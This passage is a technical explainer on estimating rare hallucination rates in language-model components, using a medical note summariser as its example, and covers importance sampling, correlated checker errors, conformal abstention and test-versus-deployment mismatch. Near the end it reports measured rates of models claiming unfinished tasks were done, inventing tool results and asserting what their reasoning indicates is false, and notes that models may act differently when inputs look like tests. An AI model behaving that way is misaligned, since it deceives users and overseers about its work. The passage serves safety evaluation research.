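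For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, an estimate from 128 outputs was typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value in 95% of repetitions. Getting within a factor of ten that often took about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Preparing each altered copy took another 38,400 outputs, which is worthwhile only when the event is rare.

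The savings shrank when the event could happen in more ways. The largest saving in computing was a factor of 35 for three words that had to appear in a set order, and 11 for three words in any order. Each figure is for the rarest event of its kind, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it fits the theory. The altered copy has to make every way of failing more likely by about the same factor, and a severe hallucination can happen in far more ways than three words can be ordered.

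Yang and colleagues monitor how much the observed weights vary, but note that this cannot reveal routes to failure that are missing from the sample. In their terms, the guiding signal needs high recall, so that it covers the whole failure. It can also cover harmless outputs, because the final check removes them. Missing part of the failure is much worse, because the estimate may then miss that part too.

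### Estimating from activations

All of these methods have to produce the failure at some point. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), also tested methods that do not have to. They used very small language models that always chose the highest-scoring next word, so only the input was random. They estimated how often a random input would lead to one particular word, for words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

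Just before choosing a word, a model computes a score for every candidate from its internal activations. Even if a word never gets the top score in testing, testers can measure how far it falls short. In the simplest method, they record this gap on many ordinary inputs, fit a bell curve to it, and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond zero, where the word would score highest. If the word falls short by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations from the average, and the estimated probability of the word scoring highest is about three in 10 million.

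The estimate depends heavily on the curve. With a standard deviation of 2.5, zero is only four standard deviations away and the estimate is about 110 times higher. Real margins may also depart from a bell curve in the extreme cases that matter. A more elaborate method splits each internal state into two parts, assumes they vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations, some of which may produce the word even though none of the inputs did. But if the parts are related, many combinations could never occur.

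Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and estimation from activations both beat ordinary sampling, and that importance sampling did better of the two. Estimation from activations might be more useful where nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, since importance sampling can't work without one. Parulekar and Liu (2026) combine activations with splitting, so the stages lie inside the model. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that activations can be good predictors of how an unfinished output will end. In both cases, sampling provides a check that the bell-curve method lacks.

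### When an estimate of zero scores well

Estimates of the probability of very rare events are often exactly zero. Yang and colleagues tried a published method that searches by making small changes to existing outputs. It worked for moderately rare events but found no cases of any event rarer than about one in 100,000. Zero is the most dangerous estimate for a safety decision, but some common measures of accuracy hardly penalise it.

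The table shows three ways of scoring an estimate when the true probability is one in a million. The first squares the relative error. The second counts the powers of ten between the estimate and the truth, which is the basis of Yang and colleagues' measure. The third is the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used. It equals r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate.

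| Estimate | Squared relative error | Powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| One in 10 million (ten times too low) | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| One in 100,000 (ten times too high) | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |

A method that always estimates zero scores better on squared relative error than one whose estimates are ten times too high, but it scores the worst possible on the other two measures. The best method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A research team ranking models may mind errors in either direction equally. For the surgeries, an overestimate could delay a useful product, while an underestimate could put false drug entries into patients' records for years. They should choose a method using a measure that penalises underestimates more, and treat an estimate of zero as a failed measurement.

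### Bounds and estimates

An unbiased estimate that is never negative will be 20 or more times too high in at most 5% of tests, because it is correct on average. If the estimate is one in 10,000, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true probability is above one in 200,000. This gives a lower bound but no upper bound, because no similar rule limits how far too low an estimate can be. From this guarantee alone, testers using importance sampling can show that a component is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

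To get an upper bound, testers must limit the weights, as Kim and colleagues did by drawing part of the test from the original distribution. If that part is a tenth and the whole test of n questions shows no failures, the 95% upper bound is 30/n, compared with 3/n for ordinary sampling. When some failures appear, testers can still calculate a valid bound, but the 30/n limit still applies to any kind of failure that the new distribution doesn't make more common. The test is therefore more precise about known failures but less sensitive to unknown ones. Ruling out a failure that hasn't been made more common, at the surgeries' limit of one in 50,000, would take 1.5 million tests, compared with 150,000 ordinary ones.

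The other methods' intervals are harder to trust. The weights used by Angell and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues can be very large for outputs that the altered copy rarely produces. Weighted ensemble sampling has a formula for its random error, but it applies only to large samples. On the story prompt, even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation about one and a half times their average, with more than 14,000 samples in each run. The accuracy of estimates from activations depends on how well the assumed curve fits.

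### Which hallucinations could be targets

To use these methods on a severe hallucination, testers need a score that rises as the failure gets closer and a reliable way to check whether it has happened. Some hazards in the note summariser's test suite have both. For the husband's apixaban, the score could be the probability of the false entry, which a developer can read from the model, and a program could check the finished note for the drug's name. A silent recording has a similar score, but a person would still have to judge whether any invented text was severe.

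For a reversed finding, the score could compare "bleeding" with "no bleeding" at the point where the note describes the symptom. Checking for the reversal is harder, because the absence of a symptom can also be expressed with "denies", "nil" or a sentence about something else. There is neither a score nor a check for an invented diagnosis that nobody has thought of. Doctors might be able to check for "any severe error" by reading every note, but no known score rises steadily as a note gets closer to any of the errors that could lead to injury.

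The checker has to be unusually accurate because the weights magnify some of its mistakes. In the first example, each real error counts as a thousandth, while a correct note from the altered copy counts as about 1.1. If the checker wrongly flags one correct note out of 500, the mistake adds about 22 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is 22 times the true failure probability. Doctors could confirm every flagged note at a reasonable cost. Even if two doctors read all 500 notes, at £5 per note each, the total would be £5,000, compared with £5.6 million for the 560,000 notes needed for the same precision without the altered copy.

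Testers can also draw 500 transcripts from real consultations, have the altered copy write one note for each, and apply the same weighting. The result then estimates the failure probability per demand instead of the risk from a single transcript. But the altered copy changes only how often the program fails on a given transcript, not which transcripts the testers draw. Like the forecasts, the test can still miss a rare kind of input, such as a visit by a mother and baby together.

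Access to the model is another obstacle. The surgeries could fill in a template and count wrong entries using only the finished product. To weight notes from an altered copy, they would need the original model's probability for every word, which a vendor may not provide. In practice, the vendor would have to run the test, and the surgeries would have to trust both its result and its choice of which failures to make more common.

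## The case for bounding the whole system instead of the component

The methods so far all try to measure or predict how often the component itself fails. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not depend on that number, because they doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to trust it. They compare fixing an AI model's faults by adjusting the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They think safety should rest on simpler parts that check, limit or replace the component's outputs.

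If a note-writing program invents a drug but something stops the entry before it reaches the record, the invention does no harm. On this view, testers need to bound the probability that a severe error gets through the whole system.

### Parts that check, limit or replace

Bloomfield and Rushby are most confident in a monitor that has no machine-learned parts. In one of their examples, an AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over and keep it inside. Engineers can verify both systems in the usual way, so the AI's error rate matters much less.

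This works when a simple program can recognise the hazard. A car's hazards are mostly other things on the road, which are hard to detect without a learned perception module. If the monitor uses the same list of objects as the driving software, it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that list. A separate monitor with its own radar could brake for anything ahead, but it might not help with a car coming from the side, and it would brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers, as in a nuclear plant, where a milder safety system usually acts before the emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, a learned safety system could change lanes early to avoid the box. The car's safety would still depend on the simple monitor, and the learned layer would only make emergency stops rarer.

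Engineers can also give the same job to several different components. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor), and it detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. But the software that combined their data kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers now have better ways to combine sensors, but don't know how to provide assurance for these methods.

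Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. A program can test a schedule for clashes without knowing how an AI wrote it. In the surgery, a conventional program could compare each drug in a draft note with the patient's prescription history and hold back any drug missing from the history until the doctor confirmed it. This would catch the false apixaban entry whatever its cause. It would miss a drug that the patient had stopped taking if the history still listed it, and it would flag everything bought without a prescription. It couldn't catch a reversed finding such as "no bleeding", because there is no second record to compare it with.

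The last arrangement is to restrict where the component works. A manufacturer might allow a car to drive itself only on motorways, and the surgeries might choose not to use the note-writing program when a mother and baby are seen together. The appointment system could enforce that rule without AI. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby propose giving each narrow driving situation its own simple monitor, such as radar and emergency braking in traffic, or longer-range cameras and speed control on a motorway. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise its situation, which they think might be possible without AI.

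### The arithmetic of a checker

Suppose that the note-writing program makes a severe error in one note per 1,000, and an automatic checker misses one error in 100. Multiplying the two gives one severe error per 100,000 notes, which is better than the surgeries' limit of one false drug entry per 50,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the program's errors. The general rule is

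P(severe error gets through) = P(severe error) × P(checker misses it, given that it occurred)

If the checker misses 30% of the severe errors that actually occur, three notes in 10,000 contain a severe error that gets through. That is 30 times the first figure and 15 times the surgeries' limit.

The same checker could have a miss rate of 1% in testing and 30% in use. Suppose it misses 30% of errors in confusing transcripts and none in clear ones. If testers plant errors at random and one transcript in 30 is confusing, they will measure a miss rate of 1%. But if the program being checked makes severe errors only in confusing transcripts, the checker will miss 30% of them in use.

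Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about pairs of diverse systems. They call it naive to assume that two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands will fail together at most once in 100 million, because nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent and some situations are hard for every system. In one accident in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving car, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any perception system's training data included such a case.

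### How often models make the same mistake

Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs, which is discouraging for a clinic that hopes to pair two of the best models.

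Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question appear to share an error. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong. To find how often a checker would miss an error, testers would also need to know how often the checker is wrong when the first model is wrong.

Later studies found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

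Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The correction used earlier for sentences from the same note gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members but had only about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the model helped more than changing the instructions.

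For a safety system, the worst case is that every checker is wrong at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People also disagreed about many of these items, and the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, so the overlap might be smaller for a clear error such as a false drug entry. The overlap would have to be far smaller before it was safe to multiply the checkers' error rates.

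*Verification Mirage* (2026) also tested checkers directly. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had given them. All six had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepted 10% of other models' errors would accept between 20% and 49% of its own.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often a checker accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems when the correct answers were known but hidden from it. On school-level problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. They think better models make subtler errors. If so, replacing a component with a better one would reduce risk by less than it reduced the component's error rate,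 and the old measurement of the checker would no longer apply.

### Adding more checks

If one check isn't enough, a developer might add several and accept only outputs that pass them all. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how well this works when some errors are harder to catch than others. In its main example, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same error is 0.3. The table applies Han's formula to a program with one severe error per 1,000 notes.

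| Checks | Severe errors per million notes, if misses are independent | Severe errors per million notes, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 153 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 |

The errors that pass one check tend to be hard to catch. The first check misses 30% of errors, the second misses 51% of those that remain, and the tenth misses 86%. After ten checks, the true error rate is about 3,000 times the rate one would calculate by assuming that the checks fail independently. If 5% of the severe errors were of a kind that this type of check never catches, the rate could not fall below 50 per million however many checks the developer added.

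These numbers come from a model with assumed values, and the real correlation could be higher or lower. Han recommends using a different kind of check, such as another model family or an outside source of evidence, instead of more checks of the same kind. He cites a study of 14 open models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when they came from outside.

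Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), are more optimistic about repeating the same check. In their method, several copies of one model vote on each output, and the program generates a new output if too few approve. They tried it on a mathematics question that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 62% of the time after a misleading objection. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval, reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would take about 50 times the original computation. Allowing that chance to differ between wrong answers raised this to 109 times.

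In a test where four of six voters had to approve an answer, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, close to the predictions of 15.5% and 17.2%. The formulas therefore work when failures are common. But the one-in-a-trillion figure rests on at most 100 sampled answers to a single question. If one answer in a million were a mistake that the voters always approved, more votes could not reduce the failure rate below about one in a million. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can rule out such an answer.

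### Abstaining with a guarantee

A system can also decline to answer when its answer seems likely to be wrong. Conformal methods use past cases to choose when to decline, and come with a mathematical guarantee. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use a simple version in a system that plans the recovery from a cyberattack. The model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each, and the system scores how closely the predictions agree. The threshold for acting comes from a procedure called split conformal calibration:

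1. Choose a score that tends to be higher when the answer is right. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor one leads to more abstention.
2. Collect n independent cases in which the system's answer would have been wrong, from the same distribution as the wrong answers it will give in use.
3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose κ, the largest acceptable chance of answering when the answer is wrong. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − κ), round it up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.
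5. In use, answer only when the score is above the threshold.

With 99 wrong answers and κ at 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. The next wrong answer's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the old scores. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the answer has a 5% chance of getting through.

When κ is small, the calculated position can exceed n. No score is then high enough, and the system always abstains. To avoid this, κ must be at least 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 labelled examples. With exactly 9,999, the system answers only if its score is higher than all of theirs.

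In this version, all 9,999 examples must be wrong answers. If severe errors occur in one note per 1,000, collecting that many would mean grading about ten million notes. A related version uses ordinary cases and limits the share of all demands on which an error gets through. It picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most κ, where k is the number of errors in the sample that score above the threshold. Even if k is zero, a target of one in 10,000 again requires 9,999 examples, but these can be ordinary notes, which would cost about £100,000 to grade at the price used earlier.

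The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and over inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and it may be unlucky. With 9,999 wrong answers in the set and the threshold at the highest score, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above one in 10,000, and a 5% chance that it is above three in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 wrong answers, as in the rule of three. Because the guarantee also averages over inputs, the system could let through every error in notes on mothers and babies and still meet it, if such notes were rare enough.

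The guarantee also covers only one attempt. When Hammar and colleagues' system abstains, it collects feedback and proposes new actions until a set passes, and each attempt is another chance for a wrong action to pass.

### What can be certified for one input

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, offers a guarantee for one particular input. The program generates answers to the same question repeatedly, and a verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the program calculates a range for the chance of an invalid answer, which is the observed share plus or minus

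√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

where δ is 5% for 95% confidence. If the whole range is within the permitted limit, the program returns the next answer it generates. If the whole range is above the limit, or the program runs out of attempts, it declines. The formula allows for checking the result after every answer, which would make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable.

A successful run certifies, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an invalid answer to this question is within the limit. The result applies only to this question, and it assumes that the answers are independent and the verifier is right. If the verifier accepts a false drug entry every time, the program will certify that entry. If the verifier is reliable, it is odd for the program to return a new answer that the verifier hasn't checked.

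Mohandas tested the method only with a limit of 40% and at most 40 answers per question. For a limit of one in 10,000, the formula would require about 350 million valid answers to a single question, while an ordinary fixed-size test would need about 30,000. The reported results also don't match the formula. Easy questions passed after 9.3 answers on average, but the formula requires at least 17 even if every answer is valid, so the experiment probably used a looser rule.

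### Errors without disagreement

Many hallucination detectors need no verifier, because they rely on disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues popularized in *Nature* in 2024. The detector samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model gives a dose of 5 mg six times, 2.5 mg three times and 10 mg once, the entropy is 0.90, which suggests that the model is guessing. If it gives 5 mg all ten times, however worded, the entropy is zero.

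Checking whether repeated samples agree can work very well when wrong answers differ from one another. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) sampled 100 programs for each coding task, ran them on the same inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. Their system answered only if the largest group was big enough. This cut the error rate of its answers from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold left no errors among its answers, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the tasks. When an error did get through, most of the sampled programs had misread the task in the same way.

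Detectors of this kind cannot catch errors that the model repeats every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model reliably answers a question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer when the prompt changes slightly. One version added a chatty introduction from a child with a school project. They measured certainty by semantic entropy and two measures based on word probabilities, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still classed as certain.

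The same questions tended to produce these errors under both of the prompts tested, so the errors were not just noise. They were at least as common in a model with 27 billion parameters as in one with 9 billion, and models trained to follow instructions were more often certain when wrong. The prompts were chosen to cause hallucinations, and the models are now old and small, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The study also left out cases where the model had learned a false fact, which would probably produce consistent errors too.

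Two 2026 papers support the main finding. *The Detectability Gap* reports that confidently repeated errors are a distinct group, and that detectors based on agreement between samples are measurably worse at finding them. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, no family of detectors did best on every benchmark. Its analysis suggests that uncertainty is a weak signal when the model has learned something false, and that checking against outside evidence is the most direct way to catch such errors.

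If 10% to 40% of severe errors in medical notes were also consistent, a detector that caught all the others would reduce a rate of one in 1,000 to between one and four in 10,000. Taking more samples would not reduce the rate further. Nobody seems to have measured what share of severe errors in medical notes are consistent.

### Testing the checker

A stricter checker lets fewer errors through, but it also holds back more correct outputs. In Rajput and colleagues' study, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, let through about 5% of wrong answers on harder mathematics problems. It rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. If one note in 1,000 contained a severe error, a checker like this would hold back about 150 good notes for every severe error. The doctor would have to review all of them, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.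 Abstention also requires a safe alternative. A doctor can write the note by hand, but a car can't always stop safely on a motorway.

A high miss rate can also go unnoticed if a company relies on the checker's own verdicts. In one experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the error rate estimated through the checker stayed near 3% while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. Somebody therefore has to measure the miss rate independently, on severe errors the component actually makes.

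Bounding the checker's miss rate takes as much work as testing the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses at most 1% of severe errors, testers need to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss. If the program makes one per 1,000 notes, doctors must read about 300,000 notes to find that many, at a cost of £3 million. By the rule of three, the same number of notes would support a limit of one in 100,000 for the program and checker together if no severe errors got through. Running the program repeatedly on the same transcripts would produce errors faster, but they would be weaker evidence. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a checker's mistakes on eight answers to the same question were so closely related that the eight answers provided only as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

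Planted errors are easier to obtain than errors the program makes itself, but a checker may also catch them more easily. A learned checker can therefore make the system much safer without making its safety much easier to prove.

A simple monitor can change this, because engineers can establish what it does without waiting for the program to fail. For example, they can test the prescription check on any number of invented drug lists for which they know the right result. If the check stopped 99% of false drug entries, the surgeries' limit would be met as long as the program put false entries in no more than one in 500 notes. Doctors could support that by checking 1,500 notes and finding no false entries, compared with 150,000 without the monitor. But the surgeries would still have to justify the 99% figure using real records, because it depends on how often a falsely entered drug already appears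 in the patient's prescription history, perhaps because she used to take it.

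## Do the test inputs match real use?

The 99% for the prescription check depends on the quality of the records behind it, and most of the other figures so far depend on their data in the same way. The rule of three, the extreme-value forecast and the conformal guarantee all assume that the test inputs follow the operational profile. Nobody expects a perfect match. Some researchers think testers can get close enough by modelling real use or replaying recordings of it. Others think any remaining doubt about the match should count against the claim, and have calculated that a small doubt can cancel most of what a long test seems to prove.

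### What a mismatch costs

Suppose the note-writing program puts the mother's drugs in the baby's record in one of every 100 notes on joint visits. Joint visits make up only 0.01% of the test consultations, because the surgeries that supplied the consultations send most mothers and babies to a separate clinic. In the surgeries that buy the program, joint visits make up 1% of consultations. The error therefore adds 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, to the failure probability in the tests. In real use it adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is five times the surgeries' limit.

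Even a test of 150,000 notes would probably miss this error. Only about 15 of the notes would concern joint visits, and there is an 86% chance that none of those would contain the error. The bound of one in 50,000 would be correct for the test consultations but wrong for the buyers' consultations.

Testers can correct the bound if they know what share of the tests and of real use each kind of input makes up. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a way to calculate a bound when the test profile differs from the profile in use. A crude but safe rule is to divide each kind of input's share in use by its share in the tests, then multiply the ordinary bound by the largest result. Here that result is 100, so the bound rises to one in 500, and the 150,000 notes give the same bound as 1,500 notes drawn from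 real use would.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a more hopeful approach. Testers model how often each class of operating conditions occurs, then reweight their existing results to match. This works when the tests contain some failures in each important class. But a class with no observed failures still contributes zero to the estimated failure rate, even if its weight is multiplied by 100. The paper's margin of error, z√(p̂/n), is also zero when the observed failure rate p̂ is zero. Reweighting adds no information about joint visits beyond what the 15 notes contain.

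*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) tracks the profile after release. It estimates each input class's failure probability as 1/(t + 2) after t clean tests and multiplies this by the class's share of use. After 15 clean tests, joint visits would add about six in a million to the estimated risk if they made up 0.01% of use, and 590 in a million once monitoring showed that they made up 1%. Reducing the higher figure to the surgeries' limit would take about 500 clean tests on joint visits. The program would almost certainly fail at least one test before then, and the testers would discover the problem.

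All three corrections need a list of classes, as does the cell method of Dong and colleagues, so they can't correct for a difference between test inputs and real use that nobody has thought to list.

### Doubt about independence

Test results can also depend on one another, for example if a whole batch of inputs happens to be easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this dependence in conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is higher. The paper also covers tests with some failures, whereas Salako and Zhao's earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022),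 covered only tests without failures.

The worst case is λ = 1, where every test gives the same result, so the component is as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. The table shows the implications for an assessor who starts with 75% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. It uses a simplified version of the model, without negative correlation.

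| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 0.35% prior chance that they are positively correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

Beyond some point, more clean tests (tests without a failure) reduce the assessor's confidence. A component that fails once in 100,000 demands has almost no chance of passing a million independent tests, so the assessor's small initial suspicion that the results are all linked becomes the better explanation for a clean record. In Salako and Zhao's example with 100,000 clean tests, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that bound to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

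A few isolated failures can help restore confidence in a bound, because they rule out perfectly linked tests, which would all pass or all fail. Even then, confidence can recover only after many more clean tests. A clean run also can't destroy confidence in software that might have no faults, but Salako and Zhao don't think this exception applies to self-driving cars, and it hardly applies to a transcriber.

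Long tests can still be useful. If testers draw separate consultations at random, the inputs are independent, and an assessor can reasonably dismiss most ordinary kinds of clustering. But random drawing can't rule out a flaw shared by the whole test. Salako and Zhao mention two such flaws, a procedure that never generates the difficult inputs and a grader that misses errors. A team would do better to look for flaws like these before paying for the second 100,000 notes.

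### Records that leave out detail

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial inputs, but they may lack details that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the case where failures are recorded but their types are not. "Fidelity" in the title means this level of detail, not how closely test inputs resemble real ones.

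Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total failure probability is at most about one in 9 billion. If no failure occurs, the number of decisions needed for 95% confidence is the same whether or not the records distinguish the two types of failure.

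Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. If nobody recorded the type, roughly another 10 billion clean decisions restore the assessor's confidence. If the type is known, and the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type, it takes about 10 trillion. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total, no number of clean decisions will restore that confidence.

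This happens because knowing the failure's type rules out some of the good monitors the assessor had believed in. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. In the worst case, all of the assessor's favourable belief was in a monitor that never intervenes needlessly and whose rare failures are all missed dangers. Recording the type rules out that monitor, but recording only "one failure" does not, so the assessor ends up claiming more confidence with less information, which can't be right. Salako and Muhammad propose doing the calculation for every combination of types that could have occurred and reporting the lowest confidence.

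Missing information about conditions can also make an analysis too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Popov, in which a supposedly conservative analysis that ignored a car's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than one that included them. Their own model covers a single "operational slice", such as dry city streets by day at a certain speed with one version of the software. A surgery's log should therefore include the type of each error, the kind of visit and the software version.

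### Replaying recorded traffic

The most direct way to get realistic inputs is to record them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counts them in real conversations with the new model.

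For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the five categories closest to confident error.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what the model's written reasoning indicates is not | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339 | 247 | 244 |
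| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 281 | 259 | 256 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

The first category leaves out ordinary hallucinations, where nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false. Its forecast was 2.5 times too low, and the last forecast was 21 times too low, but the forecast for invented tool results correctly showed a threefold rise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

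Over all 20 categories, the replay forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Replay was more useful where behaviour changed, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes in prohibited content across three releases, compared with seven for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

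Replayed conversations also look real to a model, which matters because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests.

The sample still excludes business customers, programmers who build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who haven't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A hospital's use would mostly fall into these groups. Old conversations also can't contain tasks that people will only attempt once the new model exists. The new model writes only one reply, so the test doesn't show how users would respond or what would go wrong later, although early experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts.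 Testing only one reply matters less for a note summariser, which usually writes one note per consultation.

Privacy also restricts the method. OpenAI removes identifying details and publishes only totals, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same data. Medical transcripts are especially hard to anonymise because a rare disease or a relative's medication can identify a patient, yet these details must be correct in the note.

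Outsiders can use public conversations instead, though less accurately. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. For the six categories most closely tied to using tools and doing longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. Either way, the old conversations gave the least accurate predictions for the categories where people's use of AI had changed most.

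Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Test items in the training data

A test input also fails to represent real use if it was in the component's training data. Suppose a model gets 5% of new questions wrong, but 40% of the test's questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. The test will show an error rate of 3%. If a test of 3,000 items finds no errors but has the same share of memorised items, only 1,800 items provide evidence about new inputs, and the upper bound on the error rate should be 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

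Public test sets are the most likely to have been in a model's training data. Asgari and colleagues used mock consultations that anyone can download, so a newer model may have trained on them. Testers can check by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training ended, then comparing its scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the old items, its score on them is probably inflated. Private consultations are safer, unless the vendor trains on its customers' data. Replayed traffic also carries some of this risk, because the conversations OpenAI replays come from users who let it use their data to improve its models.

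Tuning a program on the test items causes the same problem without any leak, as it did when Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts.

### Kinds of input not yet seen

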